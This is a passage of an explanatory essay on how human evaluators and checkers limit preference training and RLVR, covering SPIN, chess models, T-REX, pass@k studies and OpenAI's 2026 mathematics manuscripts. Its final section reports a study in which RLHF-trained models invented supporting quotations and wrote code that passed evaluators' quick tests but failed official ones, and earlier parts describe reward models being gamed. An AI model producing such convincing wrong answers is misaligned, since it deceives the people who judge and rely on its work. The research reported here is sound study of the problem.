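where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. In the crash example, annotators wrote the useless advice A 70% of the time and the workaround B 30% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.5, B rises to 76%. The correct fix C stays at zero however large its reward, because zero multiplied by any finite number is zero. An actual language model would give C some small probability, but the forum data would contain no comparison that involved it.

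Yuan and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate answers from SHP and StackExchange, giving more weight to the answers people preferred. Compared with equal weighting, this made the models better at predicting people's preferences and worse at predicting what other people would write. Giving more weight to the least preferred answers, or shuffling the weights, also made the models worse at predicting human answers. So even when all the text is human, preference training moves a model away from typical human writing. The study measured how closely the models resembled people, not how good their answers were, and a model that reliably wrote the forum's best answers would also differ from its average user.

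The study also gives some evidence that people don't judge answers by how human they seem. Yuan and colleagues built scores that almost always distinguished human answers from a model's. The same scores did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at predicting which of two answers of similar length people preferred in three datasets.

### Answers that people edited

Developers can also add human writing to a model's samples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators compared responses from two different models, then improved the one they preferred, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Some of the resulting data therefore ranks three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

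Editing can add responses to the data that the model would almost never sample. In the version of the crash example where the correct fix is very rare, 10,000 pairs will almost certainly not contain it. But suppose annotators edit the better response in 1,000 of those pairs, and 20 of the edits turn the workaround into the correct fix. Each ranking of three responses yields three comparisons, two of which involve the edited response, so the data would contain 40 comparisons with the correct fix.

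The annotators in that example never wrote the fix from scratch, but a workaround might lead them to the faulty line of code. When an annotator gives feedback and the model rewrites its answer, they may produce something that neither sampling from the model nor the annotator's unaided writing would have. Someone still has to notice what is wrong with the first answer.

The procedure appears to determine the ranking, on the assumption that an edit is an improvement. If an annotator replaces a correct but unfamiliar command with a familiar one that fails, the model learns to prefer the command that fails.

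### Self-play fine-tuning: the demonstration always wins

Human ability strictly limits the model when the labels don't depend on quality. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SPIN, which starts with a model that has already learned from demonstrations. The model writes a new answer to each prompt, and SPIN pairs it with the demonstration. The demonstration always counts as the better answer, so the method needs no evaluator. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round.

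Let $y$ be the demonstration, $y'$ the model's answer, $p_t$ the current model and $p_\theta$ the model being trained. SPIN minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

where $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves in each round. Training makes the demonstration more likely than before relative to the model's own answer. The formula is the same as DPO's, except that DPO takes the better response from a human or AI judgement and SPIN always takes the demonstration.

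Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops when the model matches the demonstrators. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, the expression inside $\ell$ averages to zero for any update to the model. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss is then at least $\ell(0)$, which is the unchanged model's loss, so no update can reduce it. If the model doesn't yet match the demonstrators, there is a value of $\lambda$ for which some update reduces the loss.

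They also show where each round leads in the ideal case:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. In the original crash example, the model gives the correct fix, C, 1% of the time and the annotators never do. The fraction in brackets is therefore zero for C, which disappears after one round. The harmful patch D disappears for the same reason. With $\lambda=1$, the model becomes a copy of the annotators, and the mean true value of its answers rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Any evaluator who recognised that C was correct could have preserved it, but SPIN treats it as a losing answer because a person didn't write it.

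One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking current data but names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's first answer puts cars in the lead and gives precise percentages, which Chen and colleagues suspect are invented. Discouraging invented figures is sensible, but training would favour the demonstration even if most people in Southampton did drive to work.

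SPIN can still be useful for a model that falls well short of its demonstrators. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. After two rounds, Zephyr did better than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

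But these demonstrations came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models rather than written by people, so the results show Zephyr catching up with a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues applied similar labels to human-written answers, using DPO to train a model to prefer them to its own. The model became only somewhat more human-like, and how much varied by subject. Training it directly to imitate the answers worked better.

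Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human data "inherently imposes a ceiling" on their method. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a similar restriction for safety. Their agent, which could be a robot, first imitates an expert, then learns from comparisons while considering only policies close to the imitation. The range of permitted policies shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. This speeds up learning if the expert is the best possible, as they assume. If the expert isn't, more demonstrations could exclude better policies that comparisons might have found.

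### Weak chess players and a stronger model

Even when a model matches the demonstrators' distribution, its performance also depends on how developers sample from it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the moves of chess games between weak players. The models learned only to predict the next characters in a game's written record, and were given no board, rules or comparisons. Some still played better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

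A model that imitates $k$ players perfectly chooses each move with their average probability:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x)$$

If the model samples each move with the probability that the players would choose it, its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature changes this by concentrating probability on the most likely move. At a temperature close to zero, the model plays whichever move the players would choose most often, which amounts to a majority vote.

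Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make a mistake, a different one for each player. Averaged over the players, the best move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 20%. At a low temperature, the model always plays the best move, although each player usually gets it wrong. If all three players make the same mistake instead, it has a probability of 60%, and the model always makes it.

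Averaging therefore removes errors that differ from player to player but not errors that most players share, so a low temperature helps only if the best answer is already the most popular. In the crash example, the annotators give useless advice 70% of the time, so a model that imitated them at a low temperature would always give it, and its mean true value would fall from 0.3 to 0. An evaluator could still pick out the workaround, since comparisons can favour an uncommon answer.

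Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023, using only players below a chosen rating. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. Models trained only on players rated at most 1000, or at most 1300, reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent can expect to win more than nine games in ten.

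The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by a single blunder after a run of reasonable moves. Someone who finds an adequate move 80% of the time will play 40 moves without an error about once in 7,500 games. A model that avoids most blunders can play error-free games far more often, even though people have played each of its moves in similar positions.

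The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves those players chose in common positions. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 may share misunderstandings that averaging can't remove. Alternatively, such small models, playing without a board, may reach their limit at around 1500 whatever games they learn from. That would fit with the two successful models ending up at about the same strength.

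Zhang and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They caution that their results show only that errors can be removed, not that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's. Removing errors can still let a model outperform individual demonstrators, and it may also have helped the supervised model in the news summarisation study.

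### Extrapolating from ranked failures

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) present T-REX, a method that starts with a set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign a reward to each moment so that better demonstrations have higher totals, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues. A reinforcement learning agent then learns by trial and error in the game or simulation to maximise the predicted reward. Unlike Christiano's team, Brown and colleagues collect no more labels while the agent learns.

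If one simulated robot runs 10 metres, another 20 and another 30, the ranking suggests that running further is better. An agent that learns this can try to run 100 metres, although none of the demonstrators ran nearly that far. An ordinary imitator would aim to run about as far as they did.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The table compares the best demonstration's score with T-REX's average score in the best of its three runs.

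| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Pessimism discourages this kind of extrapolation unless the reward depends on known features in a simple way, as in the four-option example from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. T-REX uses a neural network that learns its own features from the screen, and nothing guarantees that its predictions hold beyond the demonstrations.

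The learned reward predicted the true score well in five games, including Breakout and Enduro. In Hero it predicted poorly and the agent scored nothing, whereas a cautious learner might have come close to the best demonstration. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games without a decisive result, similar to the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they stopped collecting labels. The enormous score in Qbert was partly luck. The reward model predicted high scores poorly there too, but the agent found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, of luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

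With demonstrations from human beginners, again ranked by true score, T-REX clearly beat the best person in three of five games, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations from the main experiment. Their majority verdicts were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but the agents still outperformed the demonstrations in five of eight games. The workers only had to recognise which of two poor attempts was better, and never saw play as good as the agent's.

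Later methods need even less human input. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) creates the ranking by adding noise to behaviour, assuming that more noise makes the behaviour worse. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX's reward learning to fixed datasets in which people have ranked only some of the recorded attempts.

### Responses from another model

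Developers can also look for better responses in another model's samples. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, write 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model scored them, and the team used DPO to train EuroLLM to prefer the best answer to a clearly worse one. They then repeated the training with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model.

With its own answers, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points on a set of tests in European languages. With aya-3B's answers, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many scores hardly changed or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the results depend on whether the answers come from the model being trained, not on how good the answers are. Coverage theory gives some reason to expect this.

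But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because aya-3B, the other source, was only a third of EuroLLM's size. The difference was also small when the team trained on all seven languages together. The average gain was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and Danish improved more with aya-3B's.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8 and 70 billion parameter models improved significantly at programming after training on examples from a larger, more capable model. This was supervised training on complete examples, so it doesn't directly test preference data. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on its own programming examples and sometimes got worse. It had no stronger Llama to learn from, so the team analysed and ran the code it wrote to see which answers worked.

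## Mathematics with an automatic checker: only sampling is left as a limit

Meta's team could test the programs Llama 3 wrote by running them, without asking people to judge them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such tests to train a model. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The checker runs a set of tests on code, and for mathematics it usually compares the final answer with a known one.

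RLVR doesn't use preference data, so no reward model has to learn from comparisons between responses. People usually still supply the problems and the reference answers or tests, but they don't judge the model's attempts. RLVR is a useful contrast here because it removes nearly all of the evaluator's errors and leaves the sampling limit in place.

A final-answer check gives full reward even to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. The judgement terms in the earlier split of the loss are therefore zero only if a right answer is all one wants, and not if one wants sound reasoning. Many tasks also have no exact check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers. For these tasks, developers use learned reward models or language-model judges, whose scores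 only approximate what people want.

### Why an answer that is never sampled earns nothing

RLVR learns from the model's own attempts, so a correct solution has to turn up before training can reward it. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

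Training makes responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $\hat A_i$ less likely. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its $\hat A_i$ is about 2.6 and that of each of the others is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will produce a correct response in about 8% of such groups. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, almost every group will contribute nothing.

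An all-or-nothing check is less informative here than a human comparison, because it gives every failed attempt a 0. A person comparing two failed attempts can still prefer the one that starts better, as the Hopper's evaluator could prefer a backward lurch to a twitch. Training on other problems may still help, because the same network answers all of them, and a technique learned on an easy problem can make success on a hard one more likely.

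Researchers measure what a model can sample with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The average pass@k over a set of problems is the share of them the model is expected to solve within $k$ attempts. Unlike best-of-N, pass@k doesn't require anyone to pick out the correct response, so it measures the sampling limit separately from the judging limit.

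A model can improve at $k=1$ and get worse at large $k$. In this invented example, training makes one problem much easier for the model but leaves it unable to solve the other.

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

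Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, to versions of each that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 2024 problems from a hard American competition. They raised $k$ as high as 1,024.

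The trained models were ahead at $k=1$. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Two models known for strong results on AIME24 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and also lost their lead. Yue and colleagues saw the same trend in code and in problems with images.

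On AIME24, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also gave the trained model's responses high probability, although that test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

Greater efficiency alone could improve results a good deal. In a separate comparison of six algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A perfect algorithm could have closed that gap by producing only answers that the base model already produced within 256 attempts.

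In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model did better than the trained one at large $k$, so training must have made some correct answers rarer. If it had only moved probability from wrong answers to right ones on each problem, $p$ would have risen everywhere, and so would pass@k at every $k$. "Reweighting" therefore doesn't quite describe the result. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Drawing 32 responses per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, and restoring the variety of the trained model's output by raising its temperature recovered only part of the loss.

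### Whether training can widen what a model samples

One reply is that these training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They periodically reset the reference policy so that the penalty for drifting from it didn't keep the model close to its starting point. They report that the trained model beat its starting model at many values of $k$ and solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt.

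This is good evidence against treating Yue and colleagues' result as a law of reinforcement learning, and they left open whether longer training would change it. But the evidence doesn't show that the solutions were absent from the starting model, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. Yue and colleagues note that success at very large $k$ can also mislead, since even random strings of tokens would eventually include a correct solution.

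Another objection is that lucky answers inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It uses another language model to check the reasoning. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even at large $k$.

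Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck matters most. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. So luck doesn't explain most of the base models' successes on the problems they checked, and the trained models depended on it about as much. But six AIME problems are very few, and the automatic judge used in the replies can also make mistakes. The results for code are harder to dismiss, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

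Some apparent counterexamples cover only small values of $k$. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models as $k$ rose to 16. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, many of the base models hadn't caught up by $k=16$ either.

The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from methods that give the model outside help. The procedure in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approaches reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written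 reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a pass@k curve well above the base model's throughout.

These results fit well with the idea that sampling is the limit. If the model samples the correct approach too rarely for the checker to reward it, someone or something else can supply it, as human demonstrations did for the Atari agents in Montezuma's Revenge. The results don't settle whether reinforcement learning would have found the same approaches without a teacher.

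Part of the dispute is about words. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "effective support expansion", which makes useful behaviour reliably reachable, from "policy reshaping", which improves behaviour that the model could already reach. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten. Mathematically this is only reweighting, because the probability was never zero, but the solution is effectively new to a developer who can draw only a thousand samples and so would probably not have found it before training.

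Yue and colleagues show that several ordinary RLVR runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters narrowed the range of problems the models could solve within a realistic number of attempts. *ProRL* gives evidence that a longer and more varied run can widen that range. Neither paper is much evidence about the largest current systems, which are trained on a different scale.

### Rewards from consequences

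Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues for relying much more on rewards that don't depend on an expert's opinion. In their view, training on human preferences usually depends on prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an agent's proposal is good before anyone has seen the consequences. A doctor might approve a health agent's advice without finding out whether any patient got better. Silver and Sutton think this usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure effects in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or a student's exam results.

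This ceiling depends on what the expert can appreciate, not on what they can write. Silver and Sutton don't object to human feedback as such. They count a person's report that a cake tasted good as grounded, because the person has eaten the cake. By the same standard, the Hopper's evaluator was judging consequences, since the clips showed what the body had done. Someone who reads the correct fix for the crash and guesses whether it works is prejudging it, while someone who installs it and uses the program for a week is judging its consequences. The same evaluator can therefore have a low or high ceiling, depending on how much of the outcome they see before they choose.

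"Impenetrable" is probably too strong even for prejudgement, because a reward model sometimes extrapolates correctly to responses that the evaluator has never seen. Grounded rewards can also be gamed, as when a tutor raises exam results by drilling past papers. And like a checker, a grounded reward can't reinforce a success until one occurs.

One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The human proofs presumably gave it a policy that succeeded often enough to learn from. After that, the checker could reward proofs that no person had written or read.

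### The 722 manuscripts

A proof is much harder to check than a final answer. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Formal proofs can avoid this problem. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before.

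On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

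The manuscripts were written by a model. They give little evidence of how training changed it, but they show how far its samples can go beyond what people had written. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof has a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

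If each family answers one problem and the results hold up, the model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the 9% would be close to a pass@1 figure. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help show where its sampling limit lies.

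### Checking since October

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the sign error to OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

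At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. People or a model must have used some other judgement to select the rest for publication. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more optimistic. In *New Math from OpenAI* he argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more by now. This argument is fair for the most famous results, which attract the most readers, but weaker for the others, because errors go unnoticed in manuscripts that nobody has read closely.

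Few people had read many of them closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects acceptance to take time. When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, almost nobody appeared to have understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper full of unclear passages and references to earlier work that didn't explain why it applied.

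Human experts have since worked through at least one major AI proof, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes as an exception among recent AI proofs for that reason. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. The result doesn't prove the hypothesis, but it rules out zeros in a strip where they might have been. People had edited the manuscript to make it more readable, which may have helped the experts.

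### What a Lean proof leaves people to check

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. Two OpenAI results outside the 722 show what this judgement involves.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It came with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof were relying on a check of a different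 proof.

The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model produced a 1,147-page proof that the theory is mathematically consistent, along with about a million lines of Lean. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the formal version matched the problem and said in November that they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

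Formal checking by machine can be quick. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If that ratio is typical, computers could keep up with the model's output.

People can't read proofs nearly that fast. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 would lack a Lean proof. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each of those would take more than eight years. Producing them at three hours each would take about 27 days of computing, not counting failed attempts, and OpenAI could run many attempts at once.

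## Evaluators short of time: approval rises, correctness does not

People who label training data usually have minutes to judge a response, while a long proof may take weeks to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained to win the approval of evaluators who are short of time. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

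### Two tasks and two deadlines

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined each right answer.

The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

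For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide, with the passage in front of them. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so they could search it but not read all of it. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests.

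These evaluators had more reason to be careful than many annotators have. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate example answers. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with an automatic reward in place of a human evaluator. The team tried two reward models on the reading task: a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.

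The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was a fair imitation of evaluators in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts. A correct program passes every test, so the only possible error was to reward an incorrect one.

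### Results before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset. A false positive here is a wrong output that an evaluator approves.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
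| False-positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), a critique of the study, reports that with the general reward, the model answered about 52% of reading questions correctly before RLHF and 50% after.

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions per comparison, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

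The error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If about half of the model's answers were right, evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. The error rate may be this high partly because the team counted "not sure" as disapproval, which is an error when the answer is right.

The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading settings and for 90% of the programmers, so unlucky recruitment doesn't explain the results. A lack of effort doesn't explain them either, because readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

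The team also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, so the algorithm was able to increase it when the reward measured it. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. On the reading task, the model's arguments were often unconvincing even when its answer was right, because training had not rewarded the arguments.

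### How wrong answers became harder to catch

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. At first this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but after training it supported the chosen answer. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model also sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards it more often stuck to one answer, and its remaining reasoning errors were subtler.

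Wrong programs from the early model typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests but failed most of the official ones. In one case, the evaluator judged the trained model's program correct though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, and recognized that the early model's program was wrong though it passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces that make code easier to follow. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

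As with the gripper's false grasp, none of this requires an intention to mislead. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "unintended" because the developers didn't ask for it. They tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Such probes can identify flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers have deliberately trained a model to write them, but this one did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Perhaps the model had no internal record that its answer was wrong, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

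### Why better coverage would not have helped

About half of the model's answers to the reading questions were right, and Chandna and colleagues measured 35% accuracy for the programming model before RLHF. People also saw the wrong answers and judged them directly. The data therefore covered both right and wrong answers, but the judgements were mistaken, so this error belongs to the judgement terms in the earlier split of the loss.

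No evaluator judged the model's outputs during training, so the automatic rewards may have been wrong on unfamiliar text. The heavily optimised Reddit summaries had the same problem, but people rejected those at a glance. Here, the outputs misled people too. If the developers had asked the same evaluators to label fresh samples under the same deadline, the evaluators would have approved many of the wrong answers, and the next reward model would have learned from those labels.

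A short calculation shows why training finds these answers. For a single prompt, write $r(a)$ for the evaluator's reward and $V(a)$ for the true value of response $a$. As in the forum example, the ideal result of training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\lambda r(a)}$ and rescales, where $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the penalty strength. As $\lambda$ rises, the averages over the policy's responses change at these rates:

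$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[V]=\operatorname{Cov}(V,r)$$

A variance is never negative, so the evaluator's reward rises as long as the responses differ in reward. True value rises only if its covariance with reward is positive, meaning that better responses to the same prompt tend to get more reward. If the evaluator can't tell correct responses from incorrect ones, that covariance is zero, so approval rises while correctness doesn't change.

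The reward is $r=V+\varepsilon$, where $V$ is the response's value and $\varepsilon$ is the evaluator's error. The average error changes at the rate $\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{Cov}(V,\varepsilon)$, so it increases unless the evaluator underrates good responses strongly enough to offset the variance. Among responses of equal value, training shifts probability from those the evaluator underrates to those it overrates, so errors that cancelled out over the original samples no longer do.

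People's verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness, but this may not be enough for training to improve correctness, because the figure covers many problems. Some of the correlation may come from easy problems, where most programs are right and also look right. Training depends on evaluators telling correct programs from incorrect ones for the same problem, and they may be much worse at that.

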